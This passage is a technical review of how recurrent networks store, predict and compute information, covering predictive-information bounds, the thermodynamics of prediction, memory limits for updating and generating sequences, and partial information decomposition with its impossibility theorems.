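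A recurrent network is similarly restricted because it has only its previous state and the new input, whereas the bottleneck's encoder sees the entire past at once and may compress it differently at each step. No network can do better than the frontier, and on some streams perhaps none can reach it at a given memory size. Part of a network's measured inefficiency may therefore come from having to update its state step by step. *Information Bottleneck Approach to Predictive Inference* describes a recursive version of the method that optimises the update rule p(s_t | s_(t-1), x_t) directly. This version also arrives at the causal states when futures are unlimited in length and prediction takes absolute priority over compression.

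### Non-predictive memory and wasted energy

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) connects a related quantity to physics. In its model, a system in contact with a heat bath has a state s_t that responds to a randomly changing signal x_t. In the first half of each time step, the signal changes from x_t to x_(t+1) while the system's state stays fixed, which does work on the system. In the second half, the system relaxes to a new state, s_(t+1), and exchanges heat with the bath.

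They define instantaneous memory as I(s_t; x_t) and instantaneous predictive power as I(s_t; x_(t+1)). With information in bits, they show that the average work dissipated while the signal changes is

k_B T ln 2 × [I(s_t; x_t) − I(s_t; x_(t+1))],

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

The proof starts from the definition of dissipated work, which is the work put in minus the gain in free energy. Free energy here means average energy minus k_B T ln 2 times H(state | signal). Since the state does not move during this half-step, the change in average energy equals the work, and the two cancel. This leaves k_B T ln 2 times the increase in uncertainty about the state given the signal, H(s_t | x_(t+1)) − H(s_t | x_t). That increase equals the difference between the two mutual informations. For example, if a system almost perfectly copies the latest input from the stream without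 double zeros, the difference is 0.667 bits. The system then dissipates about 0.46 k_B T each time the signal changes, or about 0.012 electronvolts at room temperature.

The equality covers only the half-step in which the signal changes. The system dissipates more energy as it relaxes, so the summed difference over a whole run is a lower bound on total dissipation. *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) finds in simple models that the bound becomes exact when the signal changes very slowly. Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at k_B T ln 2, and the result adds the summed difference to that minimum.

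The bound requires a system that starts in equilibrium and does not influence the signal. It also requires relaxation to lower the free energy, an assumption that *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) makes explicit. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) concludes that any sufficiently efficient system must encode a predictive representation of its environment. This holds only for systems that keep some memory, a condition stated in the 2012 paper, because a system with no memory also has a difference of zero. The result does not estimate the energy use of a network running on a digital computer, where h_t is a list of numbers and not the physical state of a system that relaxes in response to the inputs.

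The one-step difference compares the state's information about the current input with its information about the next one, whereas the split's non-predictive information compares the whole past with the whole future. The two are equal for the copying system because both its state and the stream's future depend only on the latest input. In general they differ, and the one-step difference can even be negative, as *Information Bottleneck Approach to Predictive Inference* points out.

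In Elman's XOR stream, the third bit of each triple is the XOR of the first two. A one-bit state can start each triple at 0 and, at each step, become the XOR of its old value and the new input. After the first bit, the state equals that bit. After the second, it equals the XOR of the two, which is the next input, and after the third it returns to 0.

| Step in the triple | I(state; current input) | I(state; next input) | One-step difference | Non-predictive information |
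|---|---|---|---|---|
| First random bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second random bit | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| XOR bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first random bit, the stored bit is non-predictive under the one-step difference, because it provides no information about the next input alone. Under the split, the same bit is fully predictive, because the next two inputs together determine it.

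## Why must a state keep information that the next prediction does not need?

Future information measures only what a state reveals about later inputs. A network may need to store more, because its outputs can depend on past inputs that don't help predict later ones. It also computes each state from the previous one, so later steps can't use any information it has dropped. Keeping an answer up to date can therefore take far more memory than storing the answer itself.

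### Scoring a state by its outputs

The raw state of the running example, which stores the last two input bits, gets three different scores, depending on the target.

It holds 0 bits about future inputs, which are independent of the past, and 1 bit about the current output y_t, the XOR of the two stored bits. About the current and later outputs together, given the later inputs, it holds 2 bits:

I(h_t; y_t, y_(t+1), ... | x_(t+1), x_(t+2), ...) = 2.

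This value is the uncertainty about the state that the outputs remove for someone who knows only the later inputs. That person starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Since y_(t+1) = x_(t+1) XOR x_t, the outputs let them work out x_t, and combining x_t with y_t gives x_(t-1). No uncertainty remains, so the value is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Outputs from y_(t+2) onwards depend only on later inputs and add nothing.

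Without the later inputs, the same outputs would provide only 1 bit. If x_(t+1) is unknown, y_(t+1) is a fair coin toss whatever x_t was.

For a network driven by inputs, future inputs therefore belong in the conditioning. The environment will supply them, and the state only has to settle how the network responds. The chain rule connects this score to future information:

I(h_t; future inputs, outputs) = I(h_t; future inputs) + I(h_t; outputs | future inputs).

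The rule does not suit tasks where the correct outputs are the next inputs. Conditioning on those inputs would leave nothing to predict, so ordinary future information is the right measure for such tasks.

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends causal states to processes that turn an input stream into an output stream. Two histories can share a state only if they give the same output probabilities for every sequence of later inputs. In the running example, each of the four possible pairs of recent inputs needs its own state.

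*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) trains networks on a target of this kind. An encoder compresses all inputs so far into a memory vector, and a decoder predicts the current and later outputs from that vector while receiving the later inputs. The recurrent network then learns to produce each memory from the previous memory and the new input. An additional loss pushes the encoder towards memories that the network can update in this way.

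### A good answer now may not support an update

A one-bit state that holds only y_t gives the current output without error, but it cannot distinguish the histories 00 and 11, which both produce y_t = 0. If the next input is 0, the output should be 0 after 00 and 1 after 11, and a network that is in the same state after both histories cannot produce both outputs. Once two histories lead to the same state, they also lead to the same state after every common continuation, a constraint that Feng and Meng (2026) call continuation consistency in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*.

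Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, report a general result for prediction: the smallest state that forecasts a fixed number of future inputs may not contain enough information to be updated when the next input arrives, but the smallest state that forecasts the entire future always does. Once one of the next five inputs has arrived, a forecast of those five covers only four future inputs, and the state may lack the information needed to forecast the new fifth. A forecast of the entire future already includes everything that could follow each possible next input.

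Even when a state keeps most of what later steps need, small losses can add up. In *What to Preserve in Recursive Computation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) associate each step with an observed event and consider how much information about that event and the next one the network loses when it compresses its state. Under assumptions about how the events depend on each other, the sum of these losses limits how much the compression can change the final forecast. If each of 100 steps loses 0.0001 bits, the final probabilities could shift by up to about 0.06 on average.

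The reverse does not hold, because a state can keep everything the final answer needs and still lose information about the events in between. Wang and colleagues also built a training method that limits an estimate of these losses. It raised the success rate on one robot-control task from 1.7% to 11.7% over three training runs, but it controls a statistic of the training data, not the losses themselves.

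### The recursive bottleneck

The recursive bottleneck in *Information Bottleneck Approach to Predictive Inference* builds updating into the method. It looks for the update rule, p(s_t | s_(t-1), x_t), that gives the most information about future inputs for a given coding cost,

I(s_t; s_(t-1), x_t).

This penalty is the information that the new state keeps about the old state and the new input together. The optimal rule has the same exponential form as before, but D now compares the forecast from s_t with the forecast from the pair (s_(t-1), x_t).

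The algorithm starts with states unrelated to the inputs, so its first pass is an ordinary bottleneck on pasts of length one. It then runs the resulting rule on the stream, estimates the probabilities of possible futures given each combination of old state and new input, and solves for a better rule. Repeating this extends the memory further back without estimating a probability for every long past.

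In a stream that repeats two random bits forever, such as 0101... or 1111..., each input equals the one two steps earlier. If the target is the next two inputs, x_t determines the second of them, so the first pass keeps x_t. On the next pass, the old state and the new input together contain the last two inputs, and the new state keeps both, which is enough to predict the stream perfectly. If the target is only the next input, x_t gives no information about it, so the first pass keeps nothing and later passes start with no more information than the first.

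The paper argues by induction that the method reaches the causal states in the limit of unlimited futures. If s_t is already the causal state, then s_t and x_(t+1) predict the rest of the future as well as the full past does, so the best s_(t+1) is the next causal state. The paper also claims that this argument works for finite futures. I think this is wrong in general, and the two-bit stream is a counterexample. In that stream, the ideal state at time t for predicting only the next input is x_(t-1). At time t+1 the ideal state is x_t, which the network cannot recover from x_(t-1) and the new input x_(t+1).

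The target also has to change for a network driven by inputs. In the running example, the recursive bottleneck's target is future inputs, so it would keep nothing.

### Keeping a count current

Feng and Meng work out how much memory a machine can need to update its state. Their machines start in a fixed state and store one of K labels after each input, which takes log2 K bits, rounded up. The update rule can be any function and can change over time.

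One task is to report the number of ones among the last n inputs. For n = 512, storing this count takes 10 bits. To update it, the machine has to subtract the bit leaving the window, which the count does not reveal. The windows 011 and 110 both have a count of 2, but if another 0 arrives, they become 110 and 100, with counts of 2 and 1.

Keeping the count exact on every history takes all n bits. If two windows differ, adding zeros to both until everything older than their most recent difference has left makes their counts differ by one. The machine must therefore have been in different states for the two windows before the zeros were added. This holds for every pair of the 2^n windows, so each needs its own state.

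Allowing some error reduces the cost. Feng and Meng use a stream in which each bit is a noisy copy of the bit n steps earlier, flipped with probability (1 − δ)/2, where δ is above 0 and at most 1/2. Any n consecutive bits are independent fair tosses, but the next n are noisy copies of them. The count is then also a forecast, because it determines the probability that the next n bits will all be ones. For a mean-square error of at most E², they prove that the memory needed is of order

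n/(1 + E²) + log n,

provided that E² stays below a fixed fraction of n smaller than 1/4. At E² = n/4 the machine needs no memory, since it can always answer n/2.

The term n/(1 + E²) comes from the need to remember inputs that are still in the window. Suppose L more inputs arrive. The count changes by the number of ones among the new inputs minus the number in the block of L inputs that left. Someone who knows the new inputs can use the machine's estimates of the count before and after to estimate the number of ones in that block, with a mean-square error of at most 4E². The new inputs alone leave an uncertainty of order √L about that number, because the copies are noisy. Once L is a large multiple of 1 + E², the machine's estimates are accurate enough that the state must have held at least one bit about the block. The window contains about n/L such blocks. The log n term is the memory needed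 to form the first count, before any input has left.

This lower bound depends on the noise. If the stream repeated its first n bits exactly, the count would never change, so a machine would need to count only once.

With noise, a queue of counts for recent blocks achieves the optimal order. For n = 512, δ = 0.02 and a root-mean-square error of about 2.5, Feng and Meng describe a machine that stores six completed block counts and one partial count in at most 47 bits. A machine that stays within 2.5 of the true count on every history needs at least 102 bits. The general theorem is about growth rates, and its explicit lower bound at this size is below one bit.

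Most of this memory would count as non-predictive. At δ = 0.02, each bit in the window carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about its copy, so the full 512-bit window carries about 0.15 bits about the future. A perfect predictor still has to store all 512 bits, because each window implies a different distribution over the next 512 inputs.

### Answering questions and generating a sequence

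A state can also be good enough to answer questions about the future but too coarse to generate it. Feng and Meng give the example of an alarm with two hidden regimes. At each step the regime stays the same with probability 0.8, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.1 in one regime and 0.9 in the other. The belief about the current regime is a single number.

A machine that stores a rounded belief can estimate the probability of any future event, such as the alarm sounding in the next thousand steps. It computes the event's probability under each regime and averages the two, weighted by the belief. A small relative error in the weights causes only a small relative error in the estimate, however far ahead the prediction extends.

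Rounding after every input does not cause a growing error either, because each Bayesian update shrinks the errors left by earlier ones. In the alarm example, at most 60% of an old error survives each step, so the total never exceeds 2.5 times the error from one rounding. For two-regime sources with all probabilities above zero, answering every question to within an error of ε in log probability takes order log(1/ε) bits. (The exceptions are sources whose inputs are independent, which need no memory.)

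A trained network may not have this stability. In *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence*, networks that had learned accurate one-step updates still drifted from the encoder's memories when they ran on their own states, even with the correct inputs. They needed another phase of training to correct the drift.

To generate a sequence, a machine samples a symbol, feeds it back as input and updates its state. If the emitted symbols determine the state, a machine with K states can produce at most K different distributions for the next symbol at each step. The exact belief takes infinitely many values over time, so the machine makes some error on average at every step. These errors add up over the T symbols, by the chain rule for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Keeping the total below ε therefore limits the average error per step to about ε/T, which requires memory of order log(T/ε).

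| Task in the alarm example, ε = 0.1 | Proven minimum (bits) | Best construction given (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions at any horizon | 3 | 5 |
| Generate 100 symbols | 3 | 9 |
| Generate 10,000 symbols | 4 | 12 |

In the generation rows, every sequence up to the stated length must have nearly the right probability. The proven minima do not establish a memory gap between generating and answering questions at these sizes, because the minimum for generating 10,000 symbols is lower than the 5 bits used for answering questions. The gap is proven only for how memory grows with T.

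The dependence on T disappears if the generator can keep private randomness. It draws a regime at random according to the stored belief, then runs the original hidden process from that regime. The rounded belief is used only once, so its error does not accumulate. In the alarm example, this takes 29 states to track the belief and two for the simulated regime, and the total of 31 still fits in 5 bits.

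The emitted symbols no longer determine the state of such a generator. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) calls such models nonunifilar and points out that they generate a process accurately but do not predict it. The generator draws its regime at random instead of inferring it from the symbols so far. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, derive the smallest generators for streams of bits in which the next bit depends only on the latest one. They find that the memory needed for prediction and for generation differs most when successive bits are almost independent. The earlier stream that repeats its last bit with probability 0.51 is close to this case, and a perfect predictor of it needs a full bit of memory.

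The other way to remove T is to allow a fixed error a for each symbol. The total allowed error is then aT, and order log(1/a) bits suffice for any length. Perplexity, a standard score for language models, also averages over symbols, so a recurrent model with enough memory for a good perplexity may have too little to keep the total error of a long continuation small. Feng and Meng's lower bound also covers a recurrent model trained to imitate another language model, but the size of the bound depends on how widely the original model's next-token distributions vary, which they leave as an empirical question.

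### Which directions a state can forget

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, describe the limits on forgetting geometrically. They define a predictive fibre as the set of all states that imply the same probabilities for every future test. Removing noise from a state without changing its future behaviour can only move the state within its fibre.

Suppose the state has d dimensions and its predictions vary along k of them. Zhang and Xu prove that an operation that preserves these predictions can erase at most d − k independent directions at any point it leaves unchanged. Erasing one of the k predictive directions would merge states with different futures. For example, if all predictions depend on the sum of two coordinates, an operation can erase their difference but must preserve their sum.

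When inputs drive a network, the future tests must include the later inputs. In the running example, the four raw states respond differently to the same later inputs, so each fibre contains a single state and there is nothing to erase, even though the state's future information is zero.

Zhang and Xu illustrate how erasing the wrong direction damages memory with a simple integrator, a system that stores a continuous value z. One of its three state coordinates holds z, and the other two contain only injected noise. The root-mean-square error in z was 0.108 when they erased only the noise coordinates, and 0.574 when they instead multiplied all three coordinates by 0.78. Ten such multiplications would leave only about 8% of a stored value. The test shows the mechanism in a hand-built system where Zhang and Xu knew in advance which coordinates mattered, but it does not measure how often trained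 networks lose stored values this way.

Discrete memories are easier to protect than continuous ones. If a network has finitely many predictive states, it can place them far apart and move a slightly disturbed state back to the nearest one. In a test with eight states and noise at every step, this reduced the state error from 0.670 to 0.187. Exact correction is impossible for a continuous range of values. Each value would need its own region of positive size, and a finite-dimensional space has room for only countably many separate regions. Noise along z therefore accumulates until new inputs provide evidence about the correct value.

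In trained networks the fibres are unknown, so Zhang and Xu choose a set of readouts to protect. On motion-sensor data, their method shrank other directions while leaving six activity readouts unchanged to within numerical precision. For linear readouts, the construction guarantees this because the method changes only directions that don't affect them. But a later update may depend on those directions. For example, in the recoded state (x_t, y_t), the readout uses only y_t, so erasing x_t would leave the current output correct but make the next one no better than a guess.

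A test on handwritten digits comes closer to protecting what later steps need, because the protected readouts covered future pixels as well as the digit's identity. A network with a linear memory received each image one pixel at a time, with noise added at every update. The digit error was 0.101 with the protection and 0.863 when all directions shrank equally.

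## Can the state's information be divided into stored, received and combined parts?

Partial information decomposition (PID) can treat a network's old state and its new input as two sources of information about its new state. Some researchers interpret the resulting parts as storage, transfer and computation. This works on single components of the raw and recoded states, where most definitions of PID detect the exclusive-or (XOR). It fails on the whole state because each definition gives the two networks the same result, and that result differs between definitions.

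### Four parts and three equations

Williams and Beer introduced PID in 2010. For two sources, A and B, and a target T, it has four parts. Redundant information, R, is what A and B each provide about T on their own. Unique information, U_A or U_B, comes from one source and not from the other. Synergistic information, S, is available only from both sources together. The parts have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

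I(A;T) = R + U_A

I(B;T) = R + U_B

I(A,B;T) = R + U_A + U_B + S.

These are three equations for four unknowns. Taking 0.1 bits from each unique part and adding 0.1 bits to both R and S leaves every total unchanged. The mutual informations fix only the difference

R − S = I(A;T) + I(B;T) − I(A,B;T),

which researchers call the co-information. To complete the decomposition they have to define one part separately, usually R, and the equations then supply the others.

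If no part may be negative, R must be at least zero, at least the co-information, and at most the smaller of I(A;T) and I(B;T). *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) places all non-negative two-source decompositions on one line segment. Along it, redundancy and synergy rise together while both unique parts shrink. The segment is a single point, and all non-negative definitions therefore agree, when one source has no information about the target or none beyond what the other source provides.

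The number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources. Three sources give 18 parts, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) calls the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. A state with hundreds of units must therefore be treated as a single source or divided into a few groups. Estimating the parts from samples adds further problems.

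### Storage, transfer and modification

Lizier, Wibral and colleagues proposed interpreting the parts as kinds of information processing. For a recurrent network, A is the old state h_(t-1), B is the new input x_t, and T is the new state h_t or one of its components. Information unique to the old state counts as storage, information unique to the input as transfer, and synergy as modification, which corresponds to computation. Redundant information is information that both the old state and the input provide.

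In a deterministic network, the old state and the input together determine the new state, so the four parts of the partial information decomposition (PID) add up to the new state's entropy. These parts are the information that only the old state provides, that only the input provides, that each provides on its own, and that the two provide only in combination.

Simpler measures mix these kinds of processing. The information that the old state provides about the new one is R + U_A, which includes any information the input also provides. Transfer entropy, an older measure, is I(x_t; h_t | h_(t-1)), which equals U_B + S. If a component is the XOR of an old bit and the input, its transfer entropy is 1 bit, although the input alone provides no information about the result.

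In practice, the target is often a single unit. In *What Should a Neuron Aim For?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) give each artificial neuron its own training goal, a weighted sum of PID parts. They describe synergy as new information created from several sources, as when a neuron compares two signals and computes an error. To classify handwritten digits, they trained neurons to favour information that the image and the correct label both provide but neighbouring neurons do not. These networks performed about as well as networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method, which uses one error signal to adjust all the weights.

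### One component at a time

Both the raw state (x_(t-1), x_t) and the recoded state (x_t, y_t) contain x_t. The other component is the stored input x_(t-1) in the raw state and the XOR y_t in the recoded state.

| Component as target | Information from old state (bits) | Information from input (bits) | Information from both (bits) | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_t (both states) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit unique to the input |
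| x_(t-1) (raw state) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit unique to the old state |
| y_t (recoded state) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit synergistic |

In each row, at least one source has no information about the target, so every non-negative PID definition gives the same answer. The raw state consists of one stored bit and one transferred bit, while the recoded state consists of one transferred bit and one modified bit. PID can detect the XOR, unlike the totals for past and future information.

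However, the result depends on the chosen components. A third network could keep (x_(t-1), y_t), and PID would describe its state as one stored bit and one modified bit. All three networks hold the same two bits of information and give the same outputs, but each has a different combination of storage, transfer and modification.

The third network also shows that PID can count a computation as storage. Its old state is (x_(t-2), y_(t-1)), which does not contain x_(t-1) as a separate component, so the network has to compute the XOR of the two old components to produce x_(t-1). PID still counts the result as 1 bit unique to the old state, because it treats the whole old state as one source. Treating the two components as separate sources would give 1 bit of synergy between them. With the old state as a single source, any processing of the state alone counts as storage, and synergy can reveal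 only computation that combines the state with the new input.

### Copying one old bit and one new bit

Using the whole new state as the target would avoid having to choose components. For the raw state, the old state then provides 1 bit about the target, the input provides 1 bit, and the two together provide 2 bits. All three values are the same for the recoded state.

The complete decompositions are also identical if the definition depends only on the probabilities of the variables' values and not on their labels, because the raw and recoded states are two labellings of the same four cases, and their old states are also relabellings of each other. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, checked 19 proposed definitions and found that all of them have this property, so none can distinguish the two networks when the target is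 the whole state.

The three values also constrain the decomposition as little as possible. The co-information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so R and S are equal, and they can take any value from 0 to 1 bit and still satisfy the equations with no negative parts. Of two popular definitions, one gives 0 bits and the other gives 1 bit.

The minimum-mutual-information rule (MMI) sets the redundancy R to the mutual information between the target and whichever source shares less with it. Here both sources share 1 bit with the target, so MMI gives 1 redundant bit, 1 synergistic bit and no unique information.

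Bertschinger et al. (2014) propose that a source has unique information only if someone who observes it can make some decision better than someone who observes the other source. This depends only on how each source relates to the target, so they consider every joint distribution that preserves those two relations and define U_A, the unique information in A, as the smallest value of I(A;T|B) among them. In this case the new state already determines the input, so only the original distribution qualifies. In that distribution, the old state provides 1 bit about the new state when the input is known, and the input provides 1 bit when the old state is known. Each source therefore has one unique bit, and there is no redundancy or synergy.

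If synergy means computation, MMI assigns 1 bit of computation to the raw network's update, even though that update only drops the oldest bit and shifts the other along. The definition of Bertschinger et al. correctly gives one stored bit and one transferred bit for this network. But it gives the same answer for the recoded state, so it assigns no computation to a network that computes an XOR at every step.

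Information theorists call this test the two-bit copy. Harder and colleagues used it to criticize Williams and Beer's original definition of redundancy, which also gives 1 redundant bit here. They argued that the definition treats equal amounts of information as the same information, even though one source reveals the first bit of the target and the other reveals the second.

One can also argue for some redundancy. If labels do not matter, the target is a variable with four equally likely values and has no old half or new half. Suppose its value is 00. The old bit rules out 10 and 11, and the new bit rules out 01 and 11, so both sources rule out 11. A definition based on such shared exclusions gives log2(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of redundancy. This definition is coherent, but like MMI, it assigns synergy to a pair of copied bits, in this case 0.415 bits, which is a drawback for separating copying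 from computation.

### Where this affects published tests

Riedl and Rosas describe a test for emergence that uses PID in the same way. Its sources are the present states of two parts of a system, and its target is their joint future state. Positive synergy indicates that the system can support emergent behaviour. With MMI, two parts that each hold a fair random bit forever and never interact have 1 bit of synergy, so they pass the test.

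Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that MMI may not suit non-Gaussian variables, but say it can still serve as an upper bound on redundancy. Since R − S is fixed, this also gives an upper bound on synergy, but a positive upper bound cannot show that synergy exists. Their experiments on groups of language-model agents used MMI, but the original analysis also tested a second redundancy measure and corrected for bias. They also describe a criterion that needs no definition of redundancy. It is the information a chosen feature of the whole system provides about its own future, minus the information each part provides about that future. If the feature is the pair of fixed bits, the result is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the two non-interacting parts do not meet the criterion.

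MMI has better support when the variables are jointly Gaussian, because several other definitions, including that of Bertschinger et al., then give the same decomposition for two sources and a one-dimensional target. The whole state of a recurrent network usually has many dimensions, so this result does not apply to it.

### How far the definitions differ

The definitions can also disagree about a single component. Many recurrent networks, including LSTMs, multiply a stored value by a gate that depends partly on the input. For bits, multiplication is the AND operation, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1. If the new component is the AND of a fair old bit and a fair new bit, each source provides 0.311 bits of information about it, and the two together provide 0.811 bits. The synergy can then be anything from 0.189 to 0.5 bits without making any part negative.

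The table gives the synergy in bits under six definitions, with one old bit and one new bit as the sources.

| Definition | How it finds redundancy | XOR component | Both bits copied | AND component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | Takes the smaller amount of information that a source provides about each target value, then averages | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| MMI | Takes the smaller of the two mutual informations | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
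| Bertschinger et al. | Minimises unique information while preserving each source's relation to the target | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Dependency constraints (James et al.) | Compares models that preserve different pairwise relations and are otherwise as random as possible | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Hi-Fi | Takes the co-information, or zero if it is negative | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Shared exclusions (Makkeh et al.) | Measures what someone learns from being told that at least one source has its actual value | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

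Hi-Fi comes from a method for ranking the importance of features, and Van Santen and colleagues show that its two-source version is at the low-synergy end of the segment. MMI is at the high-synergy end. For the AND component, the definition of Bertschinger et al. gives the same result as MMI, with no unique information even though the two inputs are independent. Critics argue that this definition inflates redundancy by introducing correlations between the sources that the real system does not have.

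Schneider and colleagues use the shared exclusions definition for training. Its synergy does not work as a measure of computation even for single components, because a component that only stores the old bit has 0.415 bits of synergy, the same as the XOR. The other parts do distinguish the two. Redundancy is 0.415 bits for the stored bit and −0.585 bits for the XOR. Advocates of such definitions interpret negative values as misinformation about the target.

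### Axioms that cannot all hold

One might hope for a better definition that avoids these problems. Recent proofs limit what any definition can achieve.

Mutual information has three properties that seem natural to require of PID. First, no part is negative. Second, relabelling a variable's values changes nothing, including when the relabelling reorders the target's components. Third, the chain rule holds, so the redundancy about a pair of components equals the redundancy about one plus the redundancy about the other given the first. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no PID with two or more sources can have all three.

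The target in the counterexample is the recoded state. If we start with the component x_t, the input provides 1 unique bit. Once x_t is known, the input adds nothing more, so the remaining bit, y_t, is unique to the old state. The total is 2 unique bits.

In the opposite order, y_t comes first. Neither the old state nor the input alone provides any information about y_t, so that bit is synergistic. Once y_t is known, the old state and the input determine each other, and either one determines x_t, so the remaining bit is redundant.

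| Order of components | First bit | Second bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_t, then y_t | Unique to the input | Unique to the old state | 2 unique bits |
| y_t, then x_t | Synergistic | Redundant | 1 redundant and 1 synergistic bit |

The chain rule requires each total to be the decomposition of the whole state, and invariance requires the two totals to be equal. The totals differ, and they are the same two answers that Bertschinger et al. and MMI give for the two-bit copy, so each definition matches one order of analysis.

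The proof needs only two consequences of non-negativity. Redundancy must be zero if either source is independent of the target, and it must equal the target's entropy if each source alone determines the target. Liardi and Down's review reports an independent version of the result, in which the chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's original axioms. Under those axioms, redundancy does not depend on the order of the sources, does not increase when a source is added, and equals the mutual information when there is only one source.

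A definition can satisfy any two of the three properties (non-negativity, invariance and the chain rule). Williams and Beer's definition is non-negative and invariant but violates the chain rule. Shared exclusions satisfies the chain rule and is invariant but allows negative parts. Matthias and colleagues construct a non-negative definition that satisfies the chain rule, but it is not invariant because its values depend on the order of the target's components.

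They consider invariance the hardest property to give up, because information measures a reduction in uncertainty, and a person's uncertainty about tomorrow's weather should not depend on whether the forecast uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. This argument is strong when applied to what an observer can learn but weaker when applied to what a network has computed, because the raw and recoded states contain the same information and differ only in how they encode it.

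Researchers who keep the other two properties and give up the chain rule can decompose the information about each component of a state, but they cannot in general combine the results into a decomposition for the whole state.

### Three or more sources

A different conflict arises when a researcher treats three or more parts of a network as separate sources. Suppose two sources are independent fair bits, a third is their XOR, and the target is all three. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, but the target's entropy is only 2 bits, so some of this information must overlap if no term in the decomposition is negative. However, any two of the sources are independent and together determine the target. For that pair, the target is a relabelled two-bit copy, so a definition that finds no redundancy in the two-bit copy must find none between any pair here.

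Rauh and colleagues used this example to show that non-negativity is incompatible with the identity property, which requires the redundancy about a copy of two sources to equal the mutual information between them. Matthias and colleagues showed that the conflict remains even if the identity property is required only for independent sources, and that the proof also assumes invariance. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition has all of these properties, but it gives a full decomposition only for two sources.

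Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, conclude that partial information decomposition (PID) is unsuitable for larger systems. They argue that the parts of information do not always add up to the whole, and propose separate measures of unique and synergistic information. For two sources they keep PID and give an explicit formula, based on a modified distribution in which the sources are independent once the target is known. Liardi and colleagues object that one of the impossibility proofs relies on an unstated assumption of non-negativity. They also find that the two-source formula assigns unique information to identical sources. A formula with this flaw could assign unique information to both an old state and an input when they carry exactly the same signal.

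The review also used an automated theorem prover to find the largest sets of properties that the known theorems allow. If there are two sources and Williams and Beer's axioms are kept, only the chain rule has to be dropped, which leaves 19 of the 20 properties considered. No existing definition has all 19. The definition of Bertschinger et al. comes closest, with 16.

### Several targets over time

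Ordinary PID treats the new state as one target, even if it has several components. Integrated information decomposition also divides the target. With two sources and two targets, information can be redundant between the sources, unique to the first, unique to the second or synergistic. The same four categories apply to the targets, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts.

*An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano, 2026) uses the method to study how systems store, transmit and transform information. One part is information that goes from redundant to unique, as when two components both hold a bit and only one holds it at the next step. Researchers often call this erasure. Another part is information that goes from synergistic to redundant, as when two components of the new state both hold the XOR of an old bit and the input.

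Calculating the 16 parts requires more definitions than ordinary PID. Mutual informations between the sources and targets, taken singly or in pairs, supply nine equations. A chosen PID definition supplies six more, three with the sources predicting the targets and three with the roles reversed. The last equation requires a definition of information that is redundant in both the sources and the targets.

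In the running example, the sources are the old state and the input, and the targets are the two components of the new state. If no part is negative, the nine mutual informations determine the whole decomposition for the raw state. One bit goes from the old state alone to the component x_(t-1) alone, and another goes from the input alone to x_t alone.

The information in the recoded state cannot be divided into parts that are all non-negative. The input alone determines x_t, which accounts for 1 bit. The old state alone provides 1 bit about the pair but none about either component, which accounts for a second bit. Determining y_t requires both sources, which accounts for a third. If no part were negative, these would be three different entries in the 4 × 4 table, each equal to 1 bit. The total information is only 2 bits, so at least one part must be negative, whatever definition supplies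 the missing equations.

The method therefore distinguishes the two states, but only because it treats their components as separate targets. It also makes the recoded state harder to interpret, because the parts are no longer amounts of information that add up.

Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano supply the missing definitions with a measure of synergy from information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space. For a single target, they build one model in which only A has a direct link to the target and another in which only B does. Synergy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the nearest distribution on a curve through these two models. This gives the decomposition a clear geometric meaning, but some part must still be negative in the recoded state, because that follows from the mutual informations alone.

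### Choosing a definition by purpose

Many researchers accept that no definition will satisfy every requirement and recommend choosing one to suit the application. Riedl and Rosas argue that no definition is universally preferable because the axioms are incompatible, so the choice should depend on domain knowledge and the type of data. Schneider and colleagues chose a differentiable definition because they need gradients for training. Matthias and colleagues suggest that violating the chain rule may be justified if a definition has a convincing practical meaning, such as the link to decisions in Bertschinger et al.

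Liardi and Down's review recommends non-negative parts if they represent information that someone could transmit or use, and a continuous definition if the data are noisy, so that small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the parts. The review also notes that if the target is the joint future of a system, a researcher interested in mechanisms may expect independent sources to provide only unique information. Requiring this would rule out MMI for a whole recurrent state.

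A definition used to measure computation should assign synergy to an XOR and none to a copy. Every non-negative definition passes this test when the target is a single component of the state. Every invariant definition fails it when the target is the whole state, because it must give the same answer for the raw state and the recoded one. Choosing a definition by its purpose can therefore settle the dispute over the two-bit copy, but it cannot make an invariant definition detect the XOR in the recoded state.

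Chicharro has argued for relaxing invariance on the target side, so that redundancy may depend on the target's components. Such a definition could distinguish the two whole states, but its result would depend on how the researcher divides the state into components, as the results for single components do.

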